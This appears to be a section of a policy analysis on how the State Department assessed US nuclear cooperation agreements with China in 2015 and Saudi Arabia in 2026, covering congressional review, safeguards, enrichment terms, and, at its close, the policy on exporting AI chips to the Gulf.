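GAO nevertheless treated the new law as a solution to several of the problems it had found. Its web page for *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Agreement* (2009) lists all three of the original recommendations as implemented. One was that State's procedures should let intelligence agencies review the final annex. State's procedures did not do this, and GAO cited the addendum instead. GAO also cited the addendum when it closed its 2010 recommendations on adequate time and the intelligence agencies' role. GAO relied on the text of the law and the Senate committee's explanation, and did not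 refer to any addendum the Director had written.

The public evidence since then is about whether the addenda were delivered, not how good they were. White House messages sending Congress the agreements with Vietnam, Taiwan and China each state that the Director is submitting an addendum separately. The White House's *Letter to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2024) states the same for the Singapore agreement. The Director's duty was evidently still part of the process twelve years after Congress created it.

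These messages list the subjects the law requires the addendum to cover, in almost the same words each time. They do not show how long the analysis is, whether it arrived in time for the committees' hearings or whether it differed from State's. Kerr and Nikitin leave the addendum out of their list of the papers the President sends to Congress, probably because the Director sends it himself. Members of the four committees can compare the addendum with the NPAS and the annex, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever led State to change an assessment.

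## China, 2015: assessing a partner that is also a military rival

President Obama sent Congress a new 30-year agreement with China on 21 April 2015, to replace the 1985 agreement, which would expire that December. The State Department now had review procedures in writing, and the intelligence agencies had to write their own addendum. Members of Congress had worried mainly about what Russia might pass on to other countries. They had the same worry about China, but they also feared that American reactor technology would make Chinese submarines quieter and harder for the US Navy to find.

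### What State told the public

The State Department included serious criticisms of China in the unclassified NPAS. Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, quoted three of them when he opened a hearing on 12 May, according to the transcript in the committee's *The Civil Nuclear Agreement with China* (2018).

The State Department wrote that China was strengthening its armed forces by acquiring foreign technology and integrating its civil and military industries, which could make modernisation cheaper and faster. It said this strategy "requires close scrutiny of all end users of U.S. technology".

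State was blunter about China's reactor sales to Pakistan. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments agree on common rules for nuclear exports. The group's guidelines bar reactor sales to countries that, like Pakistan, keep some nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. The other members accepted the Pakistani plants China had already started, but China later agreed to build more. State called the later reactors inconsistent with the commitments China made when it joined.

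The third criticism was about Chinese companies that sold sensitive goods abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015) quotes State as writing that such sales remained "a significant concern" despite better regulations, and that Washington had sanctioned several Chinese companies and individuals since 1997. State-owned companies had improved their record. Most of the firms still under sanctions were small or medium-sized private ones, most of which sold dual-use goods.

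State left all three problems open, but it was surer of some than others. It could point to reactors in Pakistan and a list of sanctioned firms. On military use, it described a Chinese strategy and told licensing officials to be careful. It did not allege that China had already misused American nuclear technology, at least in the passages that Corker and the Congressional Research Service quoted.

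The administration still supported the agreement. Frank Klotz, the under secretary of energy for nuclear security, told the committee that it met every requirement of the Atomic Energy Act. The Secretaries of State and Energy had recommended it, and Obama had determined on 10 April that it would not create an unreasonable risk to US defence and security, according to the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination on the Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (2015).

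### The submarine question

The risk to the US Navy came largely from one component of the AP1000 reactor, the coolant pump, which drives water through the reactor to carry away its heat. Westinghouse had sold China four of these reactors in 2007. The pump's manufacturer, Curtiss-Wright, had first developed the sealed design for American submarines, where it reduces noise that could reveal the boat's position, and then scaled it up for power stations. *US-China Civilian Nuclear Cooperative (123) Agreement* (2015), a brief against the agreement's terms in the hearing papers of the U.S. House of Representatives, gives this history.

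At the Senate hearing, Robert Menendez, a Democrat, asked whether China could reverse-engineer the pumps for its submarines and whether its military was trying to. Thomas Countryman, the assistant secretary who ran the State Department's non-proliferation bureau, replied that he had information on this and had discussed it at a briefing the previous night. When Menendez asked whether it was wiser or necessary to answer only in a classified setting, Countryman said it was necessary.

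That briefing was a classified hearing, and the committee had permission to hold it at 6 p.m. on 11 May, according to the Congressional Record's *Authority for Committees to Meet* (2015). In public, the officials also put off a question from Senator Edward Markey about whether the Chinese government had tried to hack the State and Energy Departments. Senator Marco Rubio later asked in writing when the US government had first learned of a potential diversion to China's military. Countryman answered that diversion was a risk in all trade with China, and referred him to the intelligence agencies.

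Countryman spoke much more freely about sales to other countries. He named Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, as a primary buyer for Iran's ballistic missile programme, and agreed with Markey that China did not enforce non-proliferation rules as strictly as the United States. American prosecutors had already charged Li, so the State Department revealed little by discussing him.

An outside reader could work out what the submarine risk was. Four members of Congress had written to the Defense Secretary about it in 2007, and a congressional commission's 2008 hearing had covered the pumps. State probably also named the pumps in the public NPAS. A later Congressional Research Service brief, *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China*, says it did, although the service's 2015 report mentions the concern without attributing it to State.

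But the public could not find out whether China had copied the pump, how much a copy would help, or what the United States had done about it, so people guessed. The Washington Free Beacon's *Senators Say China Diverted U.S. Nuclear Technology to Submarines in Violation* based its headline on senators' questions. The House brief then cited the article to support its answer that China was not complying with the 1985 agreement.

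Even Corker went further than the public testimony when he remarked that the witnesses had clearly said China was violating the existing agreement. On diversion to submarines, Countryman had said only that it *would* be a violation. Corker may have misheard, or he may have been thinking of what he had learned in the classified hearing the night before. People without access to that hearing could not tell which.

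### Preventing a risk or managing it

Corker asked Countryman to confirm that China would use the agreement to speed up its military development. Countryman said that China would certainly try to benefit from any technology it received, including for military purposes, and that American licensing officials had the means to frustrate the effort. Corker took this as an admission that this would happen. Neither offered public evidence about how often such attempts succeed, which an assessment of the controls most needed.

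Klotz instead wrote that the agreement would help the United States "manage and mitigate" the risk of diversion, and that it would be safer with an agreement than without one. He told the committee that without an agreement, China could buy reactors from Russia, France, South Korea or Japan, and Washington would lose its insight into the Chinese programme.

He had a good case. If the 1985 agreement lapsed, American companies could no longer sell China reactors or fuel, but they could still share technology under Part 810. The agreement also gave the US government no right to take back its goods on expiry. According to the House brief, Westinghouse had handed over 75,000 technical documents at the start of the AP1000 deal, eight years before State wrote its new assessment.

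However, State had to judge whether the controls were adequate to *ensure* peaceful use. An agreement can easily be better than nothing, which was Klotz's test, and still fail to meet that standard. Menendez complained that US policy seemed to be moving from stopping proliferation to managing it, and the wording of the Act gives his complaint some support.

### The terms that answered the risks

The new agreement was stricter than the old one in several ways. It required China to place all nuclear material from the United States, and any made with American equipment or technology, under its IAEA safeguards agreement, whereas the 1985 agreement had relied on exchanges of information and visits. This improved controls on fuel and plutonium but did little to prevent China from copying the pumps, because inspectors account for nuclear material and do not look for copied machinery.

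The two governments would keep lists of approved activities and recipients for technology transfers and review them every year. These transfers would come under the agreement, so a Chinese company that misused American know-how would put China in breach of a binding commitment. Previously, the United States had relied on separate assurances that the Chinese government gave under Part 810.

This was the closest the agreement came to the "close scrutiny of all end users" that State had called for. Klotz said the lists would improve oversight and speed up decisions. The House brief objected that approving companies and technologies in advance would make each transfer harder to review. Both could be right, since officials might study a company carefully once a year and then look less closely at what it bought. How well the lists worked would depend on what the United States knew about the companies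 on them.

The agreement also required the two governments to train companies in both countries on its rules, so that no company could claim not to know them. Training would help with careless exporters, but it would not help if the Chinese government wanted the technology for its navy. The United States could suspend cooperation if China broke the agreement. When Corker asked whether the threat of suspension was real, Countryman replied that his job was non-proliferation policy and that he was satisfied with the agreement.

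The new terms were looser on reprocessing. The United States consented in advance to China separating plutonium from used American-supplied fuel, at facilities under IAEA safeguards or eligible for them, once the two governments had agreed on the practical arrangements. It also consented to enrichment below 20 per cent. Countryman defended this by arguing that withholding consent would have no practical effect, because China already had nuclear weapons and its own enrichment and reprocessing plants.

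The House brief pointed out that China could withdraw a plant from safeguards whenever it wanted. Once a country has stockpiled separated plutonium, the brief argued, it can make bombs within days or hours, too soon for any inspection system to give useful warning. The Congressional Research Service thought such a diversion improbable. China already had an estimated 1.8 tonnes of military plutonium, and no country had used reactors of the AP1000's general type to make plutonium for weapons. The service also expected China to keep its arsenal limited "in the near future", but the agreement runs until 2045.

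### Candour in a document that supports a deal

State showed that it could support an agreement with China and still write frankly about the country. The criticisms are the most believable parts of the NPAS, because State had good reason to play them down. They were also useful to Corker, who could quote them when challenging the administration.

But State was most specific about what was already public, such as the reactors in Pakistan and the sanctions. The evidence on submarines was secret, so readers got a general warning and perhaps the name of a component. State's frankness also posed little risk to the agreement, because State could call for close scrutiny without showing that scrutiny would work.

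Countryman's position made an unfavourable conclusion even less likely. He told the committee that his bureau's job was to negotiate these agreements, and that he would still be negotiating if he were not satisfied with this one. The same bureau had drafted the classified annex for Russia in 2008. An official in his place can readily admit that China is a difficult partner, but would find it much harder to admit that the controls he has just negotiated are inadequate.

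### What Congress and the regulators did next

In 1985 Congress had approved the first agreement on the condition that the President certify China's non-proliferation record before any exports began. No President did so until 1998. Countryman credited those conditions with getting China to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran and some of its cooperation with Pakistan, and to publish its first lists of the nuclear and dual-use goods it controlled. In the talks on the new agreement, by contrast, American negotiators did not raise Chinese companies' sales to Iran and North Korea, though Countryman said he pressed China on those sales constantly in other meetings.

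Corker suggested at the end of the hearing that the Senate might attach conditions again, but it did not. Rubio and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution against the agreement, and two House members introduced one to approve it. Congress had acted on neither when the review period ended on 31 July. The agreement took effect on 29 October, according to the official text, *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America* (Treaties and Other International Acts Series, 2015).

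Countryman had predicted that completing the agreement would make China better at blocking dual-use exports. But in 2019 State reported that Chinese companies and individuals had continued to supply missile programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan in 2018, according to *China*, a Congressional Research Service survey of the country's nuclear and missile exports. This does not prove him wrong, because they might have supplied even more without the agreement.

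The executive branch later tightened its licensing policy for nuclear exports to China. Its recommendations now start from a presumption of approval for some exports and a presumption of denial for others. The Energy Department told the Congressional Research Service that a presumption of denial can be overridden only if the United States can develop and enforce measures that sufficiently reduce the proliferation risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still evaluates each recommendation independently. The commission also suspended the general licence that had let companies ship radioactive material and deuterium to China General Nuclear, a large state-owned power company, without applying case by case.

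The new policy came closer than the agreement's lists to the scrutiny State had called for, because it singled out a particular buyer and required officials to show that their controls would work. But it left the question of the pumps open, and in April 2025 the NRC invited public comments on Curtiss-Wright's application to export reactor pumps and parts to China, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Considers Sending Nuclear Pumps to China* (2025).

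## Saudi Arabia, 2012 to 2026: an assessment of a contested agreement

Unlike China, which already had nuclear weapons when the State Department assessed its agreement in 2015, Saudi Arabia has neither nuclear weapons nor a power reactor. But its crown prince has said publicly that it would get a bomb if Iran did. The NPAS that Congress received in August 2026 therefore had to address the danger that American help would bring a new country closer to a weapon. By then, members of Congress had been trying to follow the negotiations for years, often with little help from the executive branch.

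### Talks that Congress had trouble following

The two governments first negotiated over a text in 2012. The American draft contained the nine criteria, and the Saudis accepted most of it. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, told GAO that about three pages remained to be settled. A second formal round in March 2018 did not change the text. In January 2020 the two sides still disagreed about enrichment, reprocessing, the Additional Protocol and some provisions that the Atomic Energy Act requires.

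GAO gathered this account for its 2020 audit of the talks, which Senators Menendez and Rubio had requested. State, the Energy Department and the National Security Council withheld most of what the auditors asked for, including the dates of meetings and the names of the agencies present, so GAO interviewed more than 30 other people instead. It identified eight occasions when American officials discussed nuclear cooperation with the Saudis and five more when they may have. For several contacts led by the Energy Department, GAO could not find out whether State had authorised, attended or known about them, although the Act puts State in charge of negotiations.

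The Act also requires the President to keep the two foreign affairs committees "fully and currently informed", and GAO could not establish that he had. State provided a list of briefings only in January 2020, after reading a preliminary draft of the audit. Two of the listed briefings were specifically about the Saudi talks, one of them for the House oversight committee. Congressional staff told the auditors about a third such briefing. The foreign affairs committees apparently had no briefing for more than a year after the March 2018 round. One former staff member learned of that round from a press article days before it took place. Another said that since late 2017 the agencies had provided information only under pressure, such as when senators held up nominations.

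Officials gave contradictory reasons for saying so little. They told one committee's staff that they had no duty to report because no negotiations were under way. In September 2019 an assistant secretary of state told a hearing that he could not give details because negotiations were continuing. The Act does not define "negotiations", which made it easier to use both excuses.

GAO suggested that Congress amend the Act to require regular briefings and to specify how promptly and fully agencies must report. It also recommended that State commit to regular briefings on its own. State agreed, and in July 2021 officials described how they were contacting committee staff every quarter to arrange briefings. GAO then closed that recommendation as implemented. Because the practice is voluntary, State could abandon it more easily than a legal duty.

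One person GAO interviewed for the audit pointed out that the intelligence addendum to an NPAS must cover a partner's export controls but need not cover its intent to develop nuclear weapons, which was the main worry about Saudi Arabia. State Department officials said they consulted the intelligence agencies more widely than the law required. They would not tell GAO whether they had started drafting an NPAS.

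### The report that must come first

In section 1264 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, Congress had by then also barred the President from submitting an NPAS for a country that has not implemented an Additional Protocol, unless he first sends Congress a report. As the Arms Control Association's *Is Trump Jeopardizing Nonproliferation Efforts to Get A Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) explains, the report must describe how the agreement would advance American security and defence interests and "not contribute to the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The President must then wait 90 days before submitting the NPAS.

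The review period for an agreement cannot begin without an NPAS, so section 1264 can delay an agreement but not stop it. Congress does not have to approve the report or find it convincing, and a President willing to write it and wait three months can go ahead.

President Donald Trump's report reached some committee leaders around 24 November 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had announced a week earlier that the nuclear negotiations were complete, during a visit that also produced a memorandum on AI. The public learned what was in the report only in February 2026, after the Arms Control Association obtained a copy. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Reuters had also seen one.

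The administration argued in the report that the agreement would "significantly reduce" the risk of proliferation, because American involvement would make the Saudi programme more transparent. It also expected the deal to restore American leadership in the nuclear market, keep competitors out of Saudi Arabia and make the electricity supply more reliable in a country that hosts American bases. Saudi Arabia would accept a bilateral safeguards agreement, with extra verification measures, in place of the Additional Protocol.

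As the Arms Control Association pointed out, the administration did not compare those measures with the Additional Protocol or explain what the United States would do if Saudi Arabia misused U.S. technology. It did list enrichment and reprocessing among the activities that the new safeguards would cover, which suggested that the agreement did not rule them out. The justification produced under Section 1264 was thus weak, but it gave Congress a useful warning, nine months before the agreement arrived, that the administration had given up on the Additional Protocol.

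### What the President sent in August 2026

The administration could have submitted the agreement as early as late February, but Trump was still reviewing a draft in May, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). He made his presidential determination on 16 July. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement on 20 July and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed it on 22 July. The text does not require Saudi Arabia to join the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which several countries recognised Israel, but on 23 July Trump posted that the agreement was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining them.

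Sources disagree on when Congress received it. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, gives 24 July. The Arms Control Association (2026), which has read the documents, and i24NEWS both date the President's letter to the Speaker of the House to 24 August. *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (Nephew, 2026) gives the same date and links to the official text, House Document 119-191. The August date is almost certainly right. The July date may come from confusion with the signing two days earlier.

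The package included the 30-year agreement, the bilateral safeguards agreement, the NPAS with its classified annex, the two confidential side letters, and a joint memorandum from Wright and Marco Rubio, now Secretary of State.

As a senator, Rubio had asked for the GAO audit and had written a bill with Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing. As Secretary of State, he was responsible for assessing an agreement that required neither.

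The side letters are unusual because they seem to contain terms of the deal rather than intelligence about the partner. One reportedly covers Saudi Arabia's preference for American suppliers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years if a joint study did not support an American-built plant. The Arms Control Association thinks that provision may be in a side letter too. Members of Congress can read the letters but cannot debate them openly, and the public cannot check their terms against the Act.

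### A path to enrichment

The public text allows Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments agree in writing after a two-year "Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study". Conversion, the step before enrichment, turns processed uranium into a gas. A Saudi plant using American technology could enrich to 5 per cent, or up to 20 per cent after another joint study.

These limits are less reassuring than they sound. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, and enrichment works by removing the others. If no uranium-235 is lost, a plant has to remove about 860 of the 1,000 atoms to reach 5 per cent and another 105 to reach 20 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons, means removing only about 27 more. A country with a stock of reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent has therefore already done most of the enrichment needed to turn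 that uranium into weapons material.

The United States has never directly transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Jane Darby Menton, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, thinks it is strange even to consider such a transfer to a country with no reactors. Menton (2026) points out in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* that most states find it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it. Wright himself has said there is "no reason in the near term" to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia.

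Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, criticised the deal when only leaks were available, but thought the enrichment terms in the official text were reasonably good. The joint study must consider proliferation and American interests as well as cost. The study also covers conversion, so Nephew expects that Saudi Arabia will be unable to make large amounts of feed material that could supply a secret plant. The agreement also bars the transfer of Restricted Data, which includes secret information about enrichment. Nephew sees this as a "black box" arrangement, in which Americans could supply a plant without showing the Saudis how it works.

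The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, disagrees. According to its *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), the agreement contains no black-box terms, and the governments would have to negotiate them separately. Both readings can be correct, because a ban on sharing secrets restrains American companies and officials without settling who would run or guard the plant. The Arms Control Association worries that Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations broke down, or that information could leak through the joint study or the Saudi nuclear regulator.

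State therefore had to judge the controls on a plant that nobody had designed and that the two governments might never build. If they decide to build it, the decision might count as a subsequent arrangement and lead to a second NPAS, but the Act does not guarantee one.

### Extra inspections, but only at covered sites

Saudi Arabia has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. For years the country relied on a reduced version for states with little or no nuclear material, and was slow to update it despite repeated requests from the agency. The bilateral safeguards agreement adds to IAEA inspections. Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA a list of "covered sites" where it cooperates with the United States, describe each building and what happens there, and submit a ten-year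 plan for its fuel-cycle activities. The first declarations are due within 180 days, and updates are due every year.

IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi described the arrangement as "added layers of very stringent verification". That seems fair for the covered sites, but the Additional Protocol applies much more widely. The table compares the arrangement with the protocol. It draws on a November brief in which the Arms Control Association (2026) urged senators to vote against the deal, and on the group's longer analysis of the documents.

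| | Bilateral safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections | At covered sites, with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already there | At all facilities on a nuclear site |
| Research sites without nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops | No access | Access |
| Uranium mines and mills | No access | Access |
| Environmental samples | At specific locations | Also across wide areas |
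| Suspected undeclared sites | The two governments consult the IAEA about how to resolve the question | Inspectors can request access |

The last row matters most. The IAEA developed the Additional Protocol after Iraq and North Korea had hidden weapons work from ordinary inspections. Inspectors who are allowed to visit only agreed sites can check whether material has gone missing from them, but they might never see a secret plant supplied from elsewhere.

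The size of the gap depends on how much of its nuclear programme Saudi Arabia builds with the United States. If it builds everything with the United States, the covered sites will include nearly all of its declared programme, and the main remaining problem will be secret facilities. A Russian or South Korean reactor would come under ordinary IAEA safeguards without the extra measures. Menton therefore advised Congress to ask whether the administration expected the Saudi programme to grow beyond American cooperation.

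The public text does not show how well the safeguards would cover the programme, because that depends on a commercial document that the governments have kept secret. Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers", but the two governments can add any company to the list in writing. The Arms Control Association cites reporting that one side letter lets Saudi Arabia use foreign companies that offer more competitive terms. Saudi Arabia has already sought bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies.

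### What State wrote about Saudi Arabia

State addressed the nine criteria in the unclassified NPAS, which was the easier part of the job. Months earlier, a State Department spokesperson had defended the draft agreement by saying that it contained all the terms required by law, according to The Star's *US nuclear power pact with Saudi Arabia lacks strict guardrails, letter says* (2026). That could be true without answering the critics, because the Act does not require the Additional Protocol or a ban on enrichment.

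In March 2018 the crown prince told CBS that Saudi Arabia did not want a nuclear bomb, but that if Iran developed one, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". State also acknowledged such remarks, calling them "concerning public statements", according to the Arms Control Association. It then noted that Saudi Arabia had repeatedly reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and wrote that the agreement contained "strong nonproliferation terms".

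This does not resolve the concern, because Saudi Arabia could sincerely intend to keep its promises for as long as Iran has no bomb, and to break them afterwards. Other Saudi leaders besides the crown prince have also raised this possibility. GAO's audit mentions reports of similar statements by King Abdullah in 2009 and Prince Turki al-Faisal in 2012. In 2022 the foreign minister said that "all bets are off" if Iran gets an operational weapon.

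It is less clear how seriously to take these statements. Some of the people GAO interviewed thought Saudi leaders were mainly sending a message to Iran. Others said lower-level officials had also seemed open to pursuing a weapon. In September 2026 the Washington Post reported a US intelligence assessment that the Saudis had not ruled out developing nuclear weapons. The classified papers may therefore have given Congress a more worrying account than the public received.

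Even without knowing what the crown prince really intends, State could have estimated how long Saudi Arabia would need to make a bomb with and without an American-supplied enrichment plant, and how much warning inspectors would give in each case. Neither the Arms Control Association nor FDD mentions such an estimate in describing the public NPAS.

State was franker about exports, writing that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". This matters because a partner must pass nothing on without American consent. The Saudi government can promise that, but it may struggle to stop a private company from passing on an item that no regulation covers. The intelligence addendum must analyse a partner's export controls, so members of Congress should have had a second account of this problem.

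The NPAS also mentions reports of nuclear activity that Saudi Arabia had not declared. Saudi Arabia denied working with China on a plant to make yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium ore, and declined to comment on reports of "an undeclared nuclear site" near al Uyaynah. The Arms Control Association says there is no evidence that the country has violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even if the yellowcake plant existed, it would not necessarily have violated the treaty, because ordinary IAEA safeguards do not apply to material at uranium mills.

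But the new arrangement appears to give inspectors little help with this kind of report. An Additional Protocol would require Saudi Arabia to declare its mills and would let the IAEA ask to see a suspicious site. The extra measures in the bilateral agreement appear not to cover mining and milling that Saudi Arabia carries out alone. The safeguards State recommended might therefore not settle the unresolved question it told Congress about.

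The State Department made a fairly modest claim for the bilateral agreement, writing that it would provide "added confidence against the possible diversion of material for a nuclear explosive device". That is believable for material at covered sites. It also fits the Act, which concerns whether a partner will misuse American assistance, not whether it has a secret programme of its own. That distinction becomes harder to maintain if the assistance includes enrichment, because Saudi engineers could use what they learned at an American-supplied plant to build another elsewhere, and counting the uranium at the first plant would not reveal the second.

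### What critics found missing

The Arms Control Association complained that the State Department had not adequately explained why Saudi Arabia refuses the Additional Protocol. This is the most important omission, because the reason affects how adequate the substitute is. A government that finds the Protocol's extra inspections intrusive or expensive presents a different risk from one that wants to keep the option of building weapons. More than 140 states have accepted the Protocol, and Trump told the IAEA's annual conference in 2020 that all countries should.

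State also did not discuss the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines on enrichment. Since 2011 members have agreed to supply enrichment or reprocessing technology only to countries with an Additional Protocol or, until they have one, "appropriate safeguards agreements" with the IAEA, such as a regional arrangement. The United States pushed for these guidelines, which are not legally binding. The administration could perhaps argue that its bilateral agreement qualifies, since the IAEA's board must approve it. But in 2015 State criticised China for selling reactors to Pakistan against the group's rules. Such complaints will be harder to make if other suppliers think the United States has made an exception for itself.

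FDD wanted more analysis of how other countries would react. The NPAS does not examine whether Turkey, Egypt or the United Arab Emirates might also seek enrichment, or how Washington could ask Iran to limit its enrichment after allowing it in Saudi Arabia. The Emirates agreed in 2009 to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, but their agreement lets them seek new terms if the United States gives a neighbour a better deal.

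Section 123 does not clearly require State to cover most of this. The Secretary has to assess the agreement's terms and controls, not its effect on Iran or the Emirates. But State went beyond those tasks when doing so helped the administration's case. According to FDD, the NPAS cites the benefit of drawing Saudi Arabia towards American suppliers instead of Chinese or Russian ones. If State includes a strategic benefit that the Act does not require, readers can reasonably expect it to include the strategic costs too.

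FDD also questioned that benefit, because there is no public evidence that China or Russia had offered Saudi Arabia enrichment or conversion. Russia often prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor, so it has a commercial reason not to help its customers make their own. China and Russia might well sell Saudi Arabia a reactor, but State needed some evidence that they would also sell it an enrichment plant.

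### The case for the agreement

The administration made a commercial argument for the agreement. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership". Exporting reactors could help American companies regain experience they have lost to foreign competitors. However, an agreement does not guarantee orders, and American reactors will probably cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones, according to the Arms Control Association.

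The non-proliferation argument also depends on those orders, because the United States would lose much of its influence over the Saudi nuclear program if Saudi Arabia bought its reactors elsewhere. GAO's interviewees noted that an American reactor would come with a ban on separating plutonium from its used fuel without US consent, a condition that other suppliers might not impose. American involvement could also help Washington see what the Saudis were doing and give it something to withhold if they misbehaved. Nephew argued that the agreement effectively gives the United States a veto over Saudi nuclear projects, through its role in the studies and the choice of sites.

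Supporters also objected to judging the deal by the "gold standard", which combines a ban on enrichment and reprocessing with the Additional Protocol. Menton thinks they have a point, since only 2 of the 26 current agreements, those with the Emirates and Taiwan, meet it. But the administration overstated the argument. At a press conference, Wright seemed to suggest that only two partners had accepted the Additional Protocol, when all but two have. The exceptions, Argentina and Brazil, have a regional safeguards system with the IAEA.

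Some experts wanted Congress to let the deal proceed but make it safer. Robert Einhorn, a former senior State Department official, argued for this in Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026). According to ZNetwork's *A Deal Without Safeguards*, he thought the agreement could help revive the American nuclear industry and strengthen ties with Saudi Arabia, while denying Russia and China an important role there.

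Congress could have approved the agreement with conditions by passing a joint resolution that let it take effect but blocked exports until, for example, Saudi Arabia adopted the Additional Protocol. It had done something similar with China in 1985. This would have kept the commercial benefits available and given Saudi Arabia a reason to accept inspections. The risk was that Saudi Arabia, which had resisted inspections for more than a decade, would choose another supplier. Trump could also have vetoed the resolution, and the original agreement would then have taken effect.

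### The debate in Congress

Section 123 requires both foreign affairs committees to hold hearings, but according to the Arms Control Association, Congress had held none in public by 30 November. At a hearing in 2015, Corker had read out State's criticisms of China and questioned the officials responsible for the agreement with China. Without a public hearing on the Saudi agreement, nobody had to explain on the record why State thought Saudi promises outweighed Saudi threats, or why it preferred the bilateral safeguards.

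Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said in November 2025 that the gold standard "has to be included" in any agreement with Saudi Arabia. A year later he defended an agreement without it, arguing, like other supporters, that the Saudis would turn to China if they could not get the technology from the United States.

Two Democrats, Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey, sponsored a resolution of disapproval. They called the agreement "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" in the Middle East (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). On 8 December the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up the resolution. Three Republicans, Rand Paul, Susan Collins and John Kennedy, joined every Democrat present in voting to take it up (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Kennedy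 called the idea that the Saudis would use the programme peacefully "an adorable thought" (Inquisitr, 2026, *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49*).

One Democrat, Chris Murphy, was absent after a stroke. His vote would have produced a tie, which defeats a motion unless the Vice President breaks it in favour. Winning the vote would only have opened debate on the resolution, and Trump would probably have vetoed it if both chambers had passed it.

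After the vote, the agreement was due to take effect on 14 December, according to Inquisitr. That is 112 calendar days after the President sent it to Congress, longer than the required 90 because the count excludes some adjournments. The timing helped the administration because Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections. If Trump had waited several more weeks to send the agreement, the count could have started again in January under the new Congress.

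The sponsors plan to return to the issue when their party takes control. Congress can still pass a law restricting exports to Saudi Arabia, although Trump could veto that too. Even if Congress does nothing, two conditions could delay trade. The IAEA's board must approve the bilateral safeguards agreement before nuclear cooperation begins, and White House officials maintain that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, according to AGSI.

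## AI chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, 2025 and 2026

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025 brought Saudi Arabia closer to obtaining American nuclear technology and AI chips. The nuclear agreement went to Congress nine months later with an NPAS that outsiders could read and criticise. For the chips, the Commerce Department published a statement of four short paragraphs saying it had authorised exports to Humain, a company backed by the Saudi government, and to G42, a state-backed AI group in Abu Dhabi. Less than eight months later, BIS let G42 bring advanced chips into the United Arab Emirates (UAE) without a licence.

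### The limits that BIS published and then dropped

The Biden administration had planned much tighter limits. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences worldwide and capped how much computing power most countries could buy. The law firm Perkins Coie puts the basic cap at 790 million units of total processing performance per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its cap by giving the United States certain assurances.

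*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes a system that treated countries differently. Close allies could buy chips without a licence, and countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal whatever the quantity. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in a middle group, for which BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and then refuse them. BIS's website had a dashboard for the country allocations.

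Companies could exceed the caps with separate permissions. A company in a capped country could buy up to 320,000 H100s if it met strict security requirements, according to Tom's Hardware. American and allied companies could get a single permission to build data centres in most of the world, provided they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. A company such as Microsoft could have built in Abu Dhabi, but could not have made it one of its main sites.

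The rule also addressed the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. BIS planned to require permission to export the weights of the most advanced closed models and to set security conditions for storing them abroad. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

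CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that the rule's caps on AI chips could push countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia towards Chinese-led AI technology. The Trump administration objected that the rule would stifle American innovation and downgrade dozens of friendly countries to "second-tier status". On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it was rescinding the rule.

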